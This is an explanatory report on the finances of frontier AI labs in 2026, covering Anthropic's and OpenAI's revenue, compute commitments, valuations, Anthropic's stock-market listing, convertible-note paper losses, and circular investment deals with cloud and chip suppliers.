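# Capital, compute and researcher pay at the frontier AI labs in 2026

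## What do the labs' headline figures measure?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best-known American ones in 2026 are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; and SpaceX, whose AI unit was formerly a separate company called xAI. Training and running these models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and the money comes from investors, lenders, suppliers and, increasingly, customers. In 2026 the labs' valuations, computing contracts and pay for leading researchers reached sizes unprecedented among young companies. These sums also matter for safety, because a company that has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars may find it harder to hold back a model or slow its research. The figures are easy to misread because press reports often compare amounts that cover different years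 and different kinds of money.

### Two kinds of lab

Anthropic and OpenAI are standalone companies that sell little besides AI, so they must raise outside money to cover any costs that their sales do not. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The AI labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX are part of larger businesses with other income, such as advertising or rocket launches. According to Futurism, Google's older businesses pay for at least part of its AI spending, whereas OpenAI has no older business.

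Big companies raise outside money too. In one week of October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to*, Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion and SpaceX signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion. But Meta can repay a lender from advertising revenue if its AI loses money, while an investor in OpenAI depends entirely on the AI business.

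### Where a lab's money goes

The largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models, or rented access to them. Labs use research compute to train new models, run experiments and do internal work. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users, so its cost grows with use. The next largest costs are staff and sales. Sales costs include the fees a lab pays to companies that resell its models.

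Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $693 million, so its running costs were about $17 billion. These figures come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times put compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion of the costs and sales, marketing and partnerships at $3.2 billion, which leaves roughly $4.8 billion for everything else, including most staff. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reported that only $2.4 billion of the compute spending supported paying customers. Nearly three quarters of it therefore went on other things, chiefly research.

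Compute cost $18.8 billion over the first nine months of the year, CNN Chile reported, so July to September must have cost more than the previous six months combined. Higher prices were part of the reason. Anthropic attributed much of its third-quarter loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

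OpenAI has published no such breakdown. The closest figures are forecasts in a private company presentation that the Financial Times saw. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and $262 billion on everything else. Compute would take 77% of the total, compared with a little over half of Anthropic's costs so far, though OpenAI's share is a five-year plan and Anthropic's comes from costs recorded in a stock-exchange filing.

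Much of the labs' staff pay is not cash. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of a share once the employee has met conditions such as years of service. Companies record both as an expense called stock-based compensation, although they pay out no cash when they grant them. Staff of a private company usually turn shares into cash through a tender offer, an organised opportunity for them and other shareholders to sell. A company that wants a start-up's researchers may use a licence-and-hire deal, in which it pays to license the start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up.

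Whether a company counts stock pay can determine whether it reports a profit or a loss. In one filing, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and an "adjusted" operating profit of $4.08 billion for the same period. The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based compensation and some other items.

### What a gigawatt is

Companies often state the size of a computing deal in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. One gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*, OpenAI executives estimate that each gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $50 billion. The $1 trillion headline figure comes from applying that estimate to deals for more than 20 gigawatts.

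A figure in gigawatts measures how much electricity a site can draw. It doesn't measure how much useful calculation the chips do with that power, and newer chips do more with the same amount. It can also include sites that aren't finished. OpenAI's data-centre contracts with the software and cloud company Oracle come to six gigawatts, most of which was still in development in September 2026, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*.

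Labs rent much of this capacity, mostly from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and, by convention, Meta, though it mainly builds for itself). Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

### Valuation, revenue and loss

The valuation that the press reports when a private company sells new shares is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the cash just raised. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The buyers got about 7% of the company. The other $900 billion is the value their price implied for the rest of the shares,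 and Anthropic cannot spend it.

Valuations also affect the loss figures. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the right to swap became more valuable, and accounting rules count the lenders' gain as a loss to the company. The operating loss, which is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was $1.26 billion and is a much better guide to how the business was doing.

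Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, its run-rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. It announced a run-rate of about $9 billion for the end of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026), but its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

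A run-rate measures the current pace of revenue. Anthropic announced a run-rate above $47 billion in May 2026, and its revenue for that quarter was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion at an annual pace. A run-rate is not a year's revenue, and the pace may not last, because many customers pay by use and can leave. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the company's audited revenue for that year was $13.07 billion.

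### Plans, contracts and cash due

A lab can abandon a spending plan it has announced, but a purchase commitment is a contractual promise to buy a stated amount in future. The strictest kind is take-or-pay, under which the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Some agreements fall between a plan and a firm commitment. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases. According to the National Law Review, it separately estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. Including those payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

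Even a firm contract total is a poor guide to what a lab will pay in any one year. An amended filing eight days later raised Anthropic's commitments to $900.9 billion, but $70.7 billion of that, less than 8%, falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, and some payments run to 2045. According to an earlier press report, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. Observer rightly warns against comparing the two totals directly, since much of the larger one falls outside that decade.

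Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. When the figure is negative, the press calls it cash burn. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 to 2030 roughly illustrates the calculation. Revenue of $840 billion, minus $856 billion for compute and infrastructure and $262 billion for everything else, leaves a burn of $278 billion. That is less than the $305 billion burn the company forecast in May, even though its planned compute spending had risen since February. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, suggests this is because partners finance much of the construction. If a cloud company pays for the building today and the lab pays rent later, the lab's burn is lower for now, but its obligation is no smaller.

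### One data centre, counted twice

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre and a lab agrees to rent it for five years at $3 billion a year. The cloud company reports $10 billion of capex, and the lab reports a $15 billion commitment. Adding the two to get $25 billion of AI investment counts the data centre twice, because the lab's rent repays the cost of building it as well as covering power, interest and profit.

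Real examples are larger, and their overlapping figures are harder to separate. Oracle expects net capex of about $70 billion in its 2027 financial year and has a backlog of $638 billion in signed orders, according to 鲍 and 张. OpenAI's six gigawatts of contracts will appear in OpenAI's spending plans, in Oracle's backlog and, as the sites are built, in Oracle's capex.

In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing most of the debt. That money can be counted as a loan, as a supplier's chip sales and as Anthropic's rent. Labs' figures also overlap with each other, because Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX's AI arm under an agreement that Grandhi says could reach $3 billion a month. To avoid double counting, a total has to include either what the owners spend or what the users pay,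 but not both.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a lab that spends the money on the supplier's products, so the same dollar can count as capital raised by the lab and then as sales by the supplier.

### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion and its $600 billion

Two figures for OpenAI's spending involve all of these confusions. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) put OpenAI's commitments to its cloud and chip suppliers at $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Futurism read this as a retreat to "well under half" of the original commitment.

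That may be part of the explanation, but one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. The larger figure covers eight years, to about 2033, while the smaller one stops at 2030. The smaller one is also a budget, whereas the trillion-dollar totals combined agreements that were much firmer than others. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* includes up to $100 billion with the chipmaker Nvidia in its list of "public and reported pledges", although Nvidia had announced that sum as money it might invest in OpenAI.

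Timing matters too, because most payments under such contracts fall in the later years, as the sites open. The venture capitalist Tunguz estimated OpenAI's commitments at $1.15 trillion from 2025 to 2035, with only about $650 billion due before the end of 2030. If that schedule is roughly right, OpenAI could have kept every contract and still spent close to $600 billion by 2030. But the schedule rests on assumptions and counts the Nvidia money as spending. OpenAI also presented the $600 billion to investors as a moderation, so some of the gap was probably a real change of plan, though the two totals alone do not show how much. The target later rose. The Wall Street Journal reported a figure of about $750 billion in July 2026, and the Financial Times reported $856 billion in September, from a company presentation prepared in July. The Financial Times figure is for "computing power and infrastructure",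 which may be a wider category.

### Which figures to trust

The best evidence is an audited set of accounts in a securities filing, because outside accountants have checked it and investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic is the only standalone lab to have published one. But the filing's 2026 figures are unaudited interim statements, as Rijo notes, and its contract figures changed between versions. The commitment to Google's cloud, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warnings that the regulator has not judged the document's accuracy and that its contents may change.

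Company statements come next. The company has to stand behind them, but it also picks the measure. Executives' off-the-cuff remarks are less precise. In late 2025, an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could promise to spend $1.4 trillion. He answered, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025). Audited revenue for the year was almost exactly $13 billion, though Altman may have meant the annualised rate.

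Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and then postponed it, so no prospectus is public. Its audited 2025 accounts, which came out through the writer Ed Zitron and were verified by the Financial Times, are strong evidence, though capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, sensibly treats them as "reported, not filed". The July presentation is weaker evidence because it consists of forecasts that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, where it had every reason to appear able to pay. Many outlets repeat the presentation's $856 billion figure, but they all rely on one Financial Times report, so their agreement adds no confirmation.

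Figures from unnamed people deserve even less weight. The $600 billion in Fortune's report came from a single anonymous source. Outside estimates such as Tunguz's deserve the least weight. They are useful for checking whether a story is consistent, but they should not replace a contract that no outsider has read.

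## What are the labs worth, and what do the prices rest on?

Until November 2026, every valuation of Anthropic and OpenAI came from a private deal in which chosen investors bought shares from the company or its staff. Anthropic now has a price that changes every trading day on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, while OpenAI remains private. These are the main prices since late 2025:

| Date | Company | Valuation | Where the price comes from |
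|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | Sale of shares by staff |
| January 2026 | xAI | about $230 billion | Funding round |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | Funding round |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | Funding round of $122 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | Funding round of $65 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 trillion | Stock-market listing |
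| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Funding round, first $11 billion paid |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.10 trillion or $1.51 trillion | Listing at $83 a share |
| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic | $1.62 trillion or about $2.2 trillion | Closing price of $121.04 |

The public learns OpenAI's valuations from the press. Fortune (2026) reported the $852 billion valuation, and Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) relayed the November price from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's May round valued it above OpenAI for the first time.

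The January price is the last that outside investors set for xAI alone, because SpaceX bought the company the following month. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), but that price also covers rockets and satellite internet, so it does not show what the AI unit alone is worth.

Investors can value younger labs highly even when they have almost no sales. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reached $12 billion in July 2025, before it had released anything. Both valuations are more than a year old and may be well out of date. Chinese labs have raised far less on the stock market than Anthropic, whose listing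 raised $93.5 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised less than $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### Two ways to count shares

The two valuations for Anthropic's listing use the same $83 share price but different numbers of shares. After the listing, Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding (already issued), worth $1.10 trillion. The fully diluted count adds shares promised but not yet issued, such as those due to staff with options and RSUs, and to Amazon, which holds convertible notes. Working from the final prospectus, capefearadvisors put that count at 18.14 billion, or $1.51 trillion.

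Press reports switch between the fully diluted and outstanding share counts. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gave the value at listing as $1.5 trillion, which is fully diluted. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) gave $1.62 trillion for 3 December, which matches the outstanding count. Comparing these figures suggests a gain of about 8% in two weeks, but the share price was 46% above the listing price. On the fully diluted count, the December price makes Anthropic worth about $2.2 trillion.

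Private valuations usually count promised shares as well as outstanding ones. Investors in Anthropic's May round paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later split, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). At that price, the $965 billion valuation implies 16.4 billion shares, well above the number outstanding even after the listing. Comparing share prices avoids this mismatch. Anthropic's share price rose 41% between May and the listing, and by 3 December it was slightly more than double the May price.

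### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June for a stock market listing. By August its investors were hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion. Gerut (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* that the company had barely made a profit.

On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. Investors had been hearing $70 billion, and AI shares fell sharply. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), the gap came from counting partners' revenue in full. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and the third-quarter results it added on 2 November showed slower growth. Technology shares fell again that week after the Democrats won control of Congress, because investors feared new restrictions on data centres. Some institutions advised Anthropic to aim for a valuation of $1.5 trillion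 to $1.6 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*. One existing shareholder reportedly suggested closer to $1 trillion.

On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued the company at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion fully diluted. Boran reports in *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much* that investors ordered about six times the shares on offer. The company then increased the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million and set the price at $83. Heavy orders are weak evidence that a price will hold. The payments company Klarna and the ticket seller StubHub also drew heavy orders, and their shares later fell below the offer price.

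The banks running the sale also used their right to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total raised in the listing to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this (Anthropic, 2026) and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. For comparison, SpaceX raised $86.2 billion in June, including its extra shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic is said to price IPO at US$83 per share, above range*.

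Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50 and briefly reached $115.10. They fell below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day. By 3 December they had reached a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Anthropic published no results during that 65% rise from the low, which shows how unsettled opinion about the company is.

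The small number of shares available to trade probably made the swings larger. The public offering covered about 8% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, and most other large holders have signed lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set period. Amazon's lock-ups last up to a year, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026). Trading in a small fraction of the shares therefore sets the value of the whole company, and the price could fall as the lock-ups end.

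OpenAI, which does not plan to list before 2027, has had more trouble getting the valuation it wants. It first sought $1.4 trillion in its autumn round, then lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the amount it was raising by $10 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still struggling in early December to complete the smaller round of $20 billion.

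### Reported revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In 2026 it took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Growth over the previous quarter was 132%, then 144%, then 47%.

In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, attributes Anthropic's slowdown to OpenAI's gains in market share, a shortage of compute and some customers' move to cheaper open models. Price cuts and discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The revenue run-rate still rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. But five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so losing one or two would matter.

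OpenAI's revenue, known mostly from leaks, was $13.07 billion in 2025, and the company has told investors to expect roughly $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter attributed this to a cool reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If OpenAI starts 2027 at $50 billion and grows by the same dollar amount each month, its annualised revenue would have to reach about $160 billion by December to bring in $105 billion for the year.

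### Prices as multiples of revenue

Investors often compare young companies by dividing valuation by a year's revenue. The simplest version uses money already earned. Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, so its fully diluted value at the listing was about 43 times revenue. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is about 36 times the revenue it expects for 2026. Run-rate revenue gives lower multiples because both companies have grown so fast:

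| Price | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Anthropic, listing, outstanding shares | $1.10 trillion | $81 billion | 13.5 |
| Anthropic, listing, fully diluted | $1.51 trillion | $81 billion | 18.6 |
| Anthropic, 3 December, fully diluted | about $2.2 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, November | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

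The December multiple for Anthropic is probably too high, since it uses October's run-rate. OpenAI's may also look higher than it should, because its $50 billion leaves out the share of sales that its partners keep. Anthropic's revenue seems to include fees to resellers, since it records them as a cost. With the $70 billion figure that investors heard in September, OpenAI's multiple would be about 18, close to Anthropic's at the listing.

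### What growth would justify these prices?

Prices this high make sense only if the labs become many times larger. Damodaran's first estimate, published in October, put Anthropic at $1.475 trillion. He assumed revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, a 27.5% operating margin and a 9.74% yearly return for investors, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?* (2026).

A simplified calculation shows how much the valuation depends on revenue. An investor who pays $1.5 trillion and wants a 9.74% annual return needs the company to be worth about $3.8 trillion after ten years, ignoring dividends and new shares. With $1 trillion of revenue, Anthropic would make $275 billion of operating profit, and $3.8 trillion would be about 14 times that, an ordinary price for a large, profitable company. Damodaran's worst case is revenue of $200 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath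 Damodaran Values Anthropic At Under $1.5 Trillion*. At the same margin, operating profit would be $55 billion, and buyers in 2036 would have to pay about 70 times that.

Damodaran expects Anthropic's revenue to be about $100 billion over the coming year, so reaching $1 trillion nine years later would take growth of about 29% a year. That is far slower than Anthropic has grown recently, but the company would have to sustain that rate until its revenue was in the same class as Amazon's and Walmart's. He later lowered his estimate of the company's value to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The price on 3 December was 57% above that.

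PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used a shorter period and estimated that Anthropic's May valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue is about $20 billion, revenue would then have to grow 60% to 70% a year. Anthropic would also have to keep 40% to 50% of revenue after the direct costs of providing its service. Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, reported that one of the lead banks on the listing forecast $600 billion of revenue by 2030. That forecast, from a bank that earns fees from selling the shares, would require revenue to grow more than 80% a year.

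In late October, capefearadvisors calculated the return to a buyer of Anthropic at a valuation of $2 trillion, which the company has since passed on a fully diluted basis. If next year's revenue were about $82 billion and then grew at the pace of Alphabet's best ten years, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. If next year's revenue were instead $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9%. The $82 billion case now looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $81 billion in October. The $193 billion case would require revenue to more than double from that pace.

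Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects these valuations, arguing that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, and that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. Damodaran's range, from below zero to $4.04 trillion, gives him some support. But a buyer at $121 is still betting on some level of future revenue, and the calculations are much more useful for showing that level than as evidence of what Anthropic is worth.

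### How Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in six months

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, and Amazon's notes show how that happens:

1. Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion. Instead of getting the money back, it can take 1.84 billion shares, which works out at about $3.37 each.
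2. The number of shares is fixed, so Amazon's claim grows with the share price. At the $58.90 that investors paid in May, the shares were worth about $108 billion.
3. Anthropic has to record the notes as a debt at their current value. The recorded debt therefore grows as the shares become more valuable, although Amazon has lent no more money.
4. Anthropic counts each increase in the debt as a loss for that period. It pays out no cash.

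Changes of this kind, on Amazon's notes and similar instruments, came to $72.4 billion in the first half, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The operating loss and about $7.7 billion of other charges account for the rest of the net loss. The net loss can be a poor guide to how the business is doing. In the second quarter, Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, but had a net loss of $66.3 billion because the May round had raised its valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion.

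Even careful readers have misread these figures. Damodaran gave an operating loss of more than $8 billion, apparently by subtracting the revaluation from the net loss and treating the rest as the cost of running the business. Business Today attributed the net loss largely to the cost of computing power. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar gap between an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, which capefearadvisors also attributes to revalued instruments.

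Boran expects the paper losses to end once the notes turn into shares, but most of Amazon's notes haven't converted. An ownership cap limits how many Amazon can convert at once, so notes covering only 293 million of its 1.84 billion shares converted at the listing. Anthropic must keep revaluing the rest against the market price. It valued them at about $70.91 a share in its latest accounts, so if the stock ends December near $121, Anthropic would record a further loss of roughly $78 billion.

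Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and suggests treating the notes as if they had already converted. The notes impose a cost on other shareholders, because Amazon's claim comes to about a tenth of the fully diluted company. But the fully diluted valuation already includes those shares, so an investor who uses it and also subtracts the paper loss counts the cost twice.

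## Why do cloud providers and chipmakers invest in labs that buy from them?

Amazon's notes give it a claim on about a tenth of Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Other big cloud companies and chipmakers have made similar pairs of deals with Anthropic, OpenAI or both. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* describes Anthropic's ties with Amazon and Google as circular financing. The risk depends largely on how much of the labs' spending the suppliers fund. That is hard to judge from press totals, which often combine cash a lab has received with cash it will get only if it meets certain conditions.

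### Investments in OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's $110B funding round draws investment from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank*. Amazon pledged $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank pledged $30 billion each. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion.

Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion on 31 March. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) says it had to pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI listed its shares in the US or met "specified milestones" before the end of 2028. GeekWire found that Amazon had blacked out the milestone definition in the published contract. The Financial Times reported that meeting it required OpenAI to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most work as well as people can. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into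 AI Investments* (2026) pointed out that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The conditions on Amazon's investment in OpenAI no longer matter, because Amazon has paid in full. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion by the start of August (Drecksler, 2026, *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*). OpenAI still has not gone public, and Amazon did not say which milestones, if any, triggered the payments. The agreement also let Amazon buy the shares whenever it chose, so the payments aren't evidence that OpenAI met a milestone, let alone built AGI.

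Nvidia's $30 billion is less than a third of the maximum it first planned to invest in OpenAI. In September 2025 the two companies signed a nonbinding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems.

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and committed about $13 billion in all. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion at the time, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has sold many new shares since then, so Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now.

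### Investments in Anthropic

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and another $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). AktienCheck's *Amazons Aktiendepot* gives a matching total of $18 billion. Press reports, including Mint's *Explained*, usually give the outdated figures of $13 billion invested and another $20 billion that Amazon may invest.

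The rest of Amazon's promise is a loan facility of up to $15 billion, which it will release in steps of $5 billion. Mint lists this separately from the $20 billion, but they probably overlap. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon promised $5 billion at once in April and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic (2026) counted $5 billion of previously promised Amazon money in its May round, which leaves $15 billion. Mint reports that Anthropic has to meet computing-capacity milestones to get the loans, but capefearadvisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, says the facility opens as Amazon delivers the compute. This is more plausible because Amazon is building the capacity. Amazon would then be lending to Anthropic just as the bills for the new capacity arrive.

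Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion depending on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts published with the prospectus let Google make the $30 billion depend on Anthropic's revenue, though Anthropic blacked out the targets. Google then bought $10 billion of shares alongside the November listing. NDTV Profit reported that, under Google's agreement, this purchase reduces the convertible notes it may still have to buy from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google has therefore paid at least $20 billion since April.

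In November 2025, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic said that its February funding round included "a portion" of the pledged money, while the commentator Siegler counts all of it as invested. Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares at the listing and Microsoft bought $1 billion, apparently on top of those pledges.

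Those purchases were part of the $26 billion private sale to seven suppliers. According to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy $2.5 billion of stock, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. AMD's purchase counts towards the $5 billion it pledged in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026).

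Broadcom has also promised up to $42 billion of credit, on the strictest terms of all. Anthropic can pay its quarterly chip rent to Broadcom with convertible notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, new notes carry 13%, and a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.9 billion over the same period. Broadcom could then also convert notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

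If Anthropic's sales disappoint, the terms of its deals let Google hold back money and make Broadcom's credit more expensive. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to keep revenue growing, in addition to its shareholders' expectations.

### How circular financing works

Amazon's deal with OpenAI shows the steps:

1. Amazon pays OpenAI $15 billion for shares. It has exchanged cash for another asset, so its profit does not change.
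2. OpenAI can spend the money on anything, including salaries or other companies' data centres.
3. OpenAI has also agreed to spend $138 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. That averages about $17 billion a year.
4. Amazon counts OpenAI's payments as revenue as it provides the service. AWS keeps about 39% of its revenue as operating profit, so an average year of the contract would add nearly $7 billion, if AI services earn the usual margin.

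Amazon therefore records any part of its $15 billion that OpenAI spends at AWS as sales, although it never recorded the original payment as a cost. Amazon still has to buy chips and electricity to provide the service, but the revenue looks the same as revenue from a customer with no ties to the company.

Amazon's first $15 billion would cover about ten months of an average year's bill, and the full $50 billion nearly three years. The bills will be smaller at first because OpenAI will start using large amounts of Amazon's Trainium chips only in 2027, according to Amazon. Amazon's money could therefore cover everything OpenAI pays AWS for several years. But over the whole contract, at least $88 billion must come from OpenAI's customers, lenders or other investors.

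Other pairs of deals have similar proportions:

| Supplier | Lab | Investment or credit promised | Paid so far | Lab's promised purchases | Promised money as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |
| Google | Anthropic | $40 billion | at least $20 billion | at least $121.3 billion | 33% |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $33 billion | $18 billion | at least $110 billion | 30% |
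| AMD | Anthropic | $5 billion | about $2.5 billion | more than $20 billion | up to 25% |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $6 billion | at least $1 billion | $44.9 billion | 13% |

Google's row leaves out what it invested before April 2026. In every row, the lab has to get most of the money it spends from sources other than the supplier. But suppliers provide their money early and the contracts run for years, so the share of the labs' spending that suppliers fund is highest at the start, when investors are deciding whether demand for AI is real.

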